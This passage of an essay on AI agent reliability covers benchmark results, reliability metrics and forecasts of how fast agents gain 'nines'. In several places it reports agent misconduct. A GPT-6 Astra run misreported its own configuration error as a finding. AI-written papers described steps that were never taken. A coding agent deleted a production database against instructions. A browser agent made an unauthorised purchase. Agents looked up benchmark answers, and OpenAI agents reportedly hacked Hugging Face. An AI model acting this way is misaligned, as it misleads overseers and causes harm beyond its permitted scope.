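Agents now finish many short, clearly specified office tasks, but the same agent often completes a task on one run and fails it on the next. On longer assignments, even the best agents rarely deliver work that an employer would accept without corrections. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' tests, since few companies publish how well their agents perform in daily use.

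### Five attempts at every task

The most thorough of these tests is the Princeton study. Rabanser and colleagues built agents on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and gave them two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, open files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where the agent talks to customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys.

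Each agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the randomness in its word choice, so any differences between runs came from subtler causes, such as hardware rounding or server load. The team warns that this may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, since some perform best with randomness.

The study's consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task. An agent that solves a task in all five of its runs scores 1, but one that solves it in four scores 0.36, and one that solves it in three scores 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three runs and denies the same refund in the other two. Two customers with identical requests could get opposite answers, which might expose the airline to legal claims.

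The study's preprint understates how consistent agents are because a statistical error gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The team explains the error on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website where it also posts current scores. On the corrected measure, the most consistent of the 15 agents scores 0.87. A task with mixed results in five runs scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so this agent got mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of its tasks.

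A developer can hide such variation by counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each of five independent attempts will succeed at least once 99.97% of the time, but all five times only 33% of the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and takes a different one each time.

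To measure robustness to wording, the team had a model rephrase each task's instructions five times, then divided the agent's accuracy on the rephrased tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the score at 1. An agent that solves 80% of the tasks as first written and 72% after rewording scores 72 / 80 = 0.9. The team also made tools fail on purpose, with a probability of 20%. Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but only two did so when the wording changed. A human clerk would probably have more trouble with failed tools than with new wording. A bank outage stops the clerk's work, but few clerks would pay the wrong supplier because the boss wrote "settle" instead of "pay".

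The predictability score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence the agent reports after a task, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose an agent pays ten invoices, gets nine right and reports 90% confidence in all ten. Its score is 1 − (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.91. Its average confidence matches its success rate, but the accounts department cannot tell which invoice to check. If the agent instead reports 95% for the nine correct payments and 30% for the wrong one, it scores 0.99, and a clerk can find the error by checking only the invoice with the lowest confidence.

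Recent models have become much better at matching their average confidence to their average success rate, but they have improved less at telling the tasks they solve from the tasks they fail. In pairs of one solved and one failed task, the most accurate agent had reported higher confidence in the solved task only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The best agent on this measure reached 75%. A firm therefore cannot yet count on an agent to identify the invoices it is likely to get wrong and pass them to a clerk.

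The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those breaches. A minor breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The two most compliant agents broke a rule in 1% and 2% of tasks, and the least compliant in 33%. Recent models generally break fewer rules than older ones, and serious breaches are rare. But the formula has the same weakness as expected loss. An agent that commits a minor breach in 2% of tasks scores 0.995, and so does one that commits a serious breach in 0.5% of them, although most firms would much prefer the first. A language model identified the breaches, which adds errors, and the tests did not include deliberate attacks such as prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in the text an agent reads.

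The table shows three of the 15 agents on the tracker. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Most accurate agent | Agent with the best overall score | Least accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 74.6% | 16.7% |
| Same result on every run | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| More confident in solved tasks than in failed ones | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
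| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy have brought only small improvements in reliability. The table partly supports this, but the two scales are hard to compare. An agent that fails five tasks out of six still scores 0.69 for reliability, partly because it fails consistently. The most accurate agent fails about three-quarters less often than the weakest agent, while the most reliable agent's score is nearly three-fifths closer to perfect than the weakest agent's. The gain in reliability is therefore smaller than the gain in accuracy, but not negligible.

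Comparing each model with the one before it gives better evidence. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, and the newest models improved only slightly on τ-bench. Even the accuracy figures need some care, because the team found many GAIA runs in which the agent had gone straight to a website that hosts the answers. The team has since blocked the common sites.

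### Newer models on office work

AI companies have released stronger models since the newest ones on Princeton's tracker, but the newer models are still inconsistent. In November 2026, researchers from several organisations, including the University of California, Berkeley, published ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats. They mixed in outdated information and phishing attempts, and ran each task three times under identical conditions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first but passed all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. About 10% of the attempts that produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement.

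In one ShellBench task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts. This is the closest published figure to the invoice agent's job, and it is far higher than the hurried clerk's estimated 20 errors in 10,000 invoices. But the researchers chose a difficult case, and most invoices in an ordinary month are easy. If one invoice in 200 were as difficult as the ShellBench task and the agent paid all the others correctly, it would also make about 20 errors in 10,000. A firm would have to examine its own invoices to find out how many are that difficult.

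OpenAI has published a more favourable figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The model answered 62.5% of questions that require finding and combining figures from real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An agent with a 91% chance of being right on each attempt would get about the same result. That may be good enough for an analyst's assistant, but it clearly isn't for an agent that pays bills unsupervised.

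The software around the model also changes the results. In ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56% of attempts in one software environment and 38.1% in another, and GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the first environment but lost to it in the second. A vendor's figure for a model is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will perform when a firm builds it on that model with its own tools.

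Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round in October in which six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, but only one attempt and no human help. Epoch graded the work on the criteria it applies to its staff, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could hand over the task.

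Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, regard this as failure, because a person still has to find and fix every mistake. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the final report could easily have believed this finding.

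Hong and colleagues also report that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

A further round in November covered newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for firms that hope to replace human approvers with a second agent.

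Epoch's standard is strict in one respect, because the models in October had a single attempt without feedback, while employees revise drafts that colleagues send back. A new employee's first draft might not have scored 100% either.

Scores also depend heavily on whether graders give partial credit. AA-Briefcase, a test from June 2026, simulates projects that last several weeks, with information scattered over thousands of messages and files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Even an agent that meets each of 20 independent requirements 90% of the time would meet all 20 only 12% of the time. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details spread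 over several sources, which makes their failures harder to notice.

GDPx is the hardest of the recent tests. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that 14 specialist firms helped write its 206 tasks, in fields that include chip design, law and finance. In one finance task, a model has to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model at the test's launch passed 12% of the tasks, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The tasks take experts up to eight hours, so the results are a poor guide to how an agent would handle routine invoices.

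OpenAI's figures on its own research staff show faster progress. In October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rate was 79% for monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users. Researchers had to supervise the agents closely, because work that looked complete could contain serious mistakes.

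### Reports of work that nobody did

An employer relies on employees to say when something has gone wrong. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had each system write a paper on every problem, for a total of 135 papers. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, according to Inc. Russia. In most cases the systems described steps they had not taken. They also gave figures that did not match their own logs, and in 21 cases they narrowed the problem without saying so.

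The exact number may be off. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, so it graded its own papers as well as the others. It passed 11 of its own 15, while no other system had more than six clean papers. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. But contradictions between a paper and a log are fairly easy to check, and even if the judge was wrong about half of the failures, more than 50 bad papers would remain.

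A firm can protect itself by checking an agent's work against records that the agent doesn't write. For example, it can check the bank statement to see whether the invoice agent has paid a supplier, rather than rely on the agent's message.

### People and agents on the same job

Few researchers have measured people and AI systems on the same task. The largest comparison is GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing legal briefs and preparing sales forecasts. Expert graders then compared work by people and by models without knowing which was which. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals. OpenAI's own models went from winning about 10% of comparisons to 35% in a year.

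GDPval is good evidence about the quality of a single piece of work but weaker evidence about reliability. Each task came with everything the model needed, whereas an employee often has to work out what the client wants and where the files are. The human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a sample of the tasks, so a rating of "as good as a human" partly reflects their taste. Their preferences also don't show how bad the worst work was, so a model could win half the comparisons and still invent a figure in one report out of 20.

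Meta has made a simpler comparison with Muse, its personal AI agent, which phones businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes. In September 2026 Reuters described internal posts about a test in which human contractors made some of the calls. According to Shivam, in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, a Meta vice-president reported that the human callers had succeeded 95% to 98% of the time and the AI alone less often. Without a figure for the AI, we can't tell how large the gap is. But even the human callers failed at 2 to 5 of every 100 calls, so an agent could match them without reaching two nines (99%).

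Google's older calling system, Duplex, shows what the AI side of such a comparison might look like. In 2019, people started about a quarter of its calls and had to step in on 15% of the rest, so the AI handled at most 64 of every 100 calls from start to finish. Duplex was a much weaker system than Muse, so its record is not a sound estimate for Muse.

In research, Epoch AI's comparison favours people, partly because the agents were competing with a human method that had already worked. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time but achieved no more than 15% of the human method's improvement. The comparison leaves out people who spent as much on ideas that failed, so it does not show how an average researcher would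 have done.

### Four failures in service

In 2025 the AI coding assistant of Replit, an online service for building software, deleted a production database, the live one a business depends on. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the agent's instructions forbade this. A competent developer could delete a live database by accident, for example by typing a command into the wrong window, but few would do it after being explicitly told not to. The database itself should have enforced the rule, as a bank's systems enforce payment limits.

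In the second failure, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, made a purchase in 2025 without the user's authorisation or confirmation, although it was supposed to involve the user in risky steps. A human assistant with the employer's credit card might misunderstand a request and buy the wrong item, but one who knowingly skipped a required approval would be breaking a rule, and the employer would probably take the card away. An employer can also take the card away from an agent, or require the card company to ask for approval.

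An earlier case involved a chatbot that could only give advice. A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling to a funeral, and it told him he could apply for a refund within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after the trip. The airline's policy excluded refunds after travel, and it refused to pay. A call-centre worker could easily have made the same mistake. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. For this kind of mistake, at least, the company was as responsible for the chatbot as it would have been for a human adviser.

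The fourth case comes from Meta's test of Muse in 2026. An employee reported that the agent had called an insurance company, which repeatedly hung up when it recognised that the caller was an AI. A human caller would not have had this problem. The agent may have made no mistake, but the customer would still have had to make the call. Meta responded by letting Muse hand such calls to human contractors. One contractor reportedly made a racist remark during a call, and some Meta employees worried that private information would reach the call centre.

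### Why nobody can give a failure rate

The public knows about these four cases because journalists wrote about them or a customer went to a tribunal. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* briefly mentions a more alarming event in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An attack on another company is hard to keep quiet, but a firm that finds and corrects 50 wrong payments has little reason to tell anyone and generally no duty to. American robotaxi companies, by contrast, must report their crashes to the regulator even when nobody has complained.

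Even if every agent failure were reported, we could not calculate failures per million actions to compare with Waymo's crashes per million miles, because nobody publishes how many actions agents take.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents. People may disagree about whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result unsafely, for example by changing a booking without checking who is calling. An agent may also encounter any website, tool or request, so there is no typical workload over which to measure a failure rate. And the conditions keep changing, because the software and data around the agent change.

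Companies' success rates may also include hidden help from people. When TechCrunch asked Perplexity's AI shopping agent to buy toothpaste, the first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours. A spokesperson said there was "human oversight providing occasional support", but Perplexity did not disclose how often people intervened. Critics make the same complaint about Waymo's remote assistants, but Waymo at least publishes its cars' miles and crashes with that help included.

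A single company with one narrow use for an agent can measure its reliability much more easily than the researchers can. The firm with 10,000 invoices a month can count errors per invoice and agree with its auditors on what a wrong payment is. It also knows which suppliers send the bills.

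## Will agents gain further nines as driverless cars did?

A firm that counts its agent's wrong payments will also want to know how fast that number will fall. Driverless cars took decades to get from the first good demonstration to a better safety record than human drivers. Agents might take as long, or they might improve much faster because they are only software.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken ten years. Karpathy, who led that work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, replied that it had taken longer and was still unfinished. A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 a friend at Waymo took Karpathy around Palo Alto in a car that drove perfectly, and he thought the product was close. But he said a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first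 nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that his team had gained two or three nines in his five years at Tesla, which comes to 20 to 30 months for each.

Karpathy expected the same "march of nines" from agents. He said companies did not hire them as interns because "they just don't work". In his view, they lacked intelligence, could not use a computer properly and could not remember what someone had told them. He thought fixing this would take about a decade. He based this estimate on intuition, after some 15 years of watching other people's AI predictions fail.

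The number of nines also depends on the unit, which Karpathy did not give. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars have an injury crash on about one ten-mile ride in 150,000, which is five nines of reliability per ride. They would have fewer nines if every blocked intersection counted as a failure, and more if the unit were a mile.

### Patel's objections

People often say that driverless cars took so long because crashes do so much harm. Patel said that human drivers make a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it had to go seven years without one. Karpathy replied that critical software has the same problem, since one mistake can leak the personal records of millions of people. Patel then weakened his own objection by noting that an agent writes code so fast that it would get through seven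 years' worth of work, and make its mistake, much sooner than a person would.

The harm a failure would cause affects how many nines an agent needs, but not how quickly it gains them. If the bank can reverse most wrong payments and limits the size of the rest, a firm can put its invoice agent to work with fewer nines than a car needs. Karpathy accepted that people who write small programs for fun can also manage with fewer nines.

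Patel's next objection was that car makers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down a side road. He argued that language models already have these abilities, so giving an agent a new kind of work might be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy doubted that the models came with that much ability, because they were "still pretty fallible" and had many gaps. Later evidence supports both. Agents can read invoices that nobody trained them on, but the Princeton tests found that most agents lose accuracy when someone rewords the instructions. Ready-made perception gives agents a head start, as Waymo's car had in 2014.

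Patel also pointed out that a car company has to build another car for each extra passenger, while another copy of a model costs little. Cars must also react within a fraction of a second, which limits the size of their models, while most office work doesn't require such fast reactions. Karpathy agreed with nearly all of this and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He still expected agents to face their own versions of what slowed the cars, such as law, insurance, public opinion and the remote staff whom passengers never see. Cheap copying will surely help a good agent spread faster than a good car did, but it doesn't show how long it takes to make the agent good.

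### Equal work still means exponential progress

Karpathy's march of nines sounds like a pessimistic forecast, but it describes very fast improvement. If each nine takes the same time *T*, the failure rate after a time *t* is

failure rate = starting rate × 10^(−*t* / *T*)

This is exponential decline. Someone who expects agents to improve exponentially can accept Karpathy's description completely and disagree only about *T*.

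Suppose the invoice agent gets 90% of 10,000 monthly invoices right in December 2026 and later gains four further nines. The table shows when it would reach each level.

| Wrong payments a month | At two years per nine | At six months per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| 100 | December 2028 | June 2027 |
| 10 | December 2030 | December 2027 |
| 1 | December 2032 | June 2028 |
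| 0.1 (about one every ten months) | December 2034 | December 2028 |

At the slow pace, the agent would match the hurried clerk's estimated 20 errors after about 3.4 years and the careful clerk's 4 errors after about 4.8 years. At the fast pace, it would take about 10 months and 14 months. A firm signing a three-year contract would therefore want to know *T* more than almost anything else about the product.

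Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work, but it can take less time if developers increase their effort. Suppose a nine takes two years of work at today's level of effort, but the effort doubles every year because developers add staff, computing power or help from AI. The next nine then takes about 15 months, and all four take 2.7 years instead of eight.

AI may be speeding up its own improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. But those scores measure how difficult a problem the models can solve. Nobody has shown that the models' consistency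 on easy work is also improving faster, and the Princeton study found that consistency had lagged.

### How METR measures progress

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. Length here means the time a human expert needs, however long the agent takes. METR pays experts to do tasks, most of them in programming, machine learning or cyber security, and records their times. It then has each agent attempt every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

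*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other probability follows from the same curve:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 70 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a year older, had a slope of about 1, so its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

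A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate can vary widely between them. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This limits how much Patel's cheap copies can improve reliability. If three copies each made independent errors 1% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But all three copies would fail on the tasks that GPT-5 always fails.

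METR's estimate of the 50% horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in early 2026, it calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These numbers have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, and only 31 tasks took eight hours or more. People had been timed on just five of those 31, and the lengths of the others were estimates.

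By May 2026 the models were nearly too capable for METR's test. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the method in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and concluded that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but the models did worse on other tasks. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

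### Why there is no 99% horizon

Firms care far more about a 99% success rate than a 50% one, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the result, because if one task in 100 has a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent scores 99%.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In its original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. If the 99% horizon also grows at that pace, agents are gaining nines steadily, and only the starting point is unknown.

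A March 2026 analysis by METR shows that the starting point is very uncertain. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures flatten METR's curve. When the analyst changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. One alternative curve caps agents' success rate at 99.5%, on the grounds that people also fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. It predicted unseen results about as well as the standard curve. If the alternative were right, agents could not reach three nines on any task, however short. The analyst did not think carefully about the 99.5% figure, but the data don't rule it out.

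### A constant chance of failing

METR cannot measure 99% reliability directly, so the philosopher Toby Ord tried to calculate it in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He started from the way errors compound over steps. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time completes all ten only about 90% of the time. To complete all ten 99% of the time, it must get each step right 99.9% of the time.

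Ord proposed that if an agent hasn't yet failed, its chance of failing in the next minute is the same throughout a task, measuring the task by how long it would take a person. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms also have one, which is why they have a half-life, and on Ord's model an agent's half-life is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to get through both days and rarely recovers from a mistake.

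With a constant hazard rate, the length of task an agent completes with probability *p* is

*h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

An agent's half-life is the length of task it completes half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the task can be about a third as long as the half-life. For 99% it can be about 1/70 as long, and for 99.9% about 1/700. An agent with a 16-hour half-life would therefore do a 14-minute task with 99% success and an 83-second task with 99.9% success. Each added nine shortens the task by a factor of ten, so the half-life has to double 3.3 times to make up for it. Using METR's first reported doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated that each nine would take about two years, close to Karpathy's pace at Tesla.

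Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The evidence came from Hamilton (2026), who fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which statisticians use when a risk changes over time:

*p* = 0.5^((*t* / *h*)^*k*)

If the shape parameter *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, failures come mostly at the start, and an agent that survives the first few minutes becomes steadily less likely to fail. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord put the typical value at about 0.6.

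This implies higher success rates on long tasks but lower rates on short ones. With the horizon still at 16 hours and *k* at 0.6, the length of task that the agent completes with 99% success falls from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. At *k* = 0.9, it would be about 9 minutes.

The difference is large for the invoice agent. Suppose a clerk takes two minutes per invoice. METR counts processing 10,000 invoices as a short task done many times, not as one long task. If invoices were like METR's software tasks, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would get about 14 of them wrong a month under the constant rate, fewer than the hurried clerk's 20, and about 170 wrong at *k* = 0.6.

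Both figures come from curves that nobody has checked for such short tasks. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's standard one on 14 models, and each did better on seven. Determining which is better would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only 1/20 as long as METR's curve does, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

There are also reasons not to take the Weibull curve literally. Hamilton's value for the people in METR's tests is 0.37. A person with that value and a 16-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks that last less than a second, and clerks do better than that. The falling hazard rate may also come partly from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in the original paper. Agents fail the hard tasks early, leaving the easy ones, so the average risk seems to fall even if the risk within each task is constant.

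How long a task takes a person is not a very good measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises smoothly with that time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. So a two-minute job may be nearly as hard for an agent as a half-hour one, and a firm can't count on gaining a nine by cutting the work into smaller pieces.

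### What METR's trend implies for each nine

The curves give different estimates of how reliable agents are now, but combining them with METR's doubling times gives an estimate of how fast agents gain nines at a task of fixed length. Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon has to double 3.3 times for each added nine. If *k* is 0.6, it has to grow 46-fold, or 5.5 doublings.

| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Time per nine, constant hazard rate | Time per nine, *k* = 0.6 |
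|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 21 months | 36 months |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 14 months | 24 months |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months | 16 months |

Two years per nine is well within this range. Six months is outside it, because at a constant hazard rate the horizon would have to double every 55 days, which is faster than any of METR's trends. The table also assumes that *k* stays the same as models improve. Hamilton found no link between *k* and model size, which gives this assumption some support.

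If the doubling times hold, the dispute over the present 99% horizon matters for a purchase this year but much less for a ten-year forecast. Going from 50 seconds to 14 minutes takes about four doublings, or a year and a half at 131 days each, so a firm that relied on the wrong curve would be off by about that long.

### Three to five nines

The Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan are less hopeful. In *New Paper*, the essay that introduced their study, they argue that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. At lower accuracy, it matters whether the errors are predictable.

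They give three reasons why they could be wrong about reliability. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running any experiments. High accuracy might also make the other qualities unimportant, since a firm might tolerate a 1% error rate even if it can't predict the errors. Finally, reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly, since a straight-line projection of the trend would reach 100% in three years. They reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

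Karpathy and METR also expect failure rates to keep falling by a constant factor, though the predictions differ over how long each fall takes. The Princeton scores imply a far slower pace than any in the table above. The weakest agent on the Princeton tracker has a reliability of 0.69, and the best has 0.87. If they represent early 2024 and mid-2026, unreliability fell from 0.31 to 0.13 in a little over two years, and a tenfold fall would take about six years. This estimate is very rough, because the weakest agent may not be the oldest and the score mixes several qualities.

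Three to five nines is also more than parity with human employees requires. The hurried clerk, with 20 errors in 10,000, has 2.7 nines, and the careful clerk, with 4 errors, has 3.4, so the lower end of the Princeton range is about right for invoices. Meta's human callers had fewer than two nines. An agent could match people at many jobs long before its remaining errors stopped mattering.

### How the forecasts have fared

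Karpathy's decade has only just begun, but some of what he said in October 2025 is already out of date. He called the use of driverless cars "pretty minimal", and Waymo's cars have since passed 270 million miles with no driver on board. His statement that agents "just don't work" as employees is also largely out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own in March and 35% in October.

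In OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks, the success rate doubled to 46% in seven months. Two ways of extending that trend give quite different times per nine. The failure rate fell from 77% to 54%, and at that pace a tenfold fall would take almost four years. But METR's curve predicts steady growth in the number of successes per failure, which rose from 0.30 to 0.85. At that pace it would grow tenfold in about 15 months, which adds one nine once an agent is reliable. The second estimate is probably better, because failure rates always fall slowly while most attempts still fail. It is close to the 14 months in the table, but it extends the curve from 46% to 99%, where OpenAI has no data.

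The time horizons METR measures have grown faster than most people expected. In early 2026, *i underestimated ai capabilities again* guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from five for the previous leader. Another post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. No slowdown had appeared by METR's November update, at least on tasks that a computer can check. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four models fit METR's results equally well and give very different forecasts.

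METR's expectation that high-reliability horizons would keep up has held so far at 80%, though unevenly. The 80% horizon grew less than fivefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon grew twelvefold. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 4 hours at 80%. That is 16 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes, in little more than a year. METR's expectation remains untested at 99%.

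Naam, a sceptic, thinks such charts mislead. On real work, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's chart to current models are 33 to 41 times as long, though the exact ratio is uncertain because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert may need only a tenth of the time. The rest probably reflects how messy real work is. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend predicts. If that continues, the faster rows of the table apply to benchmarks but not to real work.

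The Princeton forecast has held up best, partly because it predicts that something won't happen soon. On the analyst test that IBTimes UK describes, GPT-6.2 Astra was only about as consistent as an agent with one nine, so it needs two more to reach the bottom of the Princeton range. If each nine takes 14 to 24 months, those two would arrive between early 2029 and late 2030, and the fourth and fifth between 2031 and 2034. Rabanser and colleagues' conclusion that agents are not on track therefore holds for next year, but it may not hold over the length of a career in accounts payable.

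A firm can estimate its own time per nine if it runs the same kind of test after every upgrade. If its agent got 200 of 10,000 test invoices wrong in January and 100 wrong in July, it gained 0.3 of a nine in six months, or one nine every 20 months. Each test should use new invoices in the same mix, because a vendor can easily tune an agent to a test it has already seen.

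## Would agents that fail as rarely as people fail in the same way?

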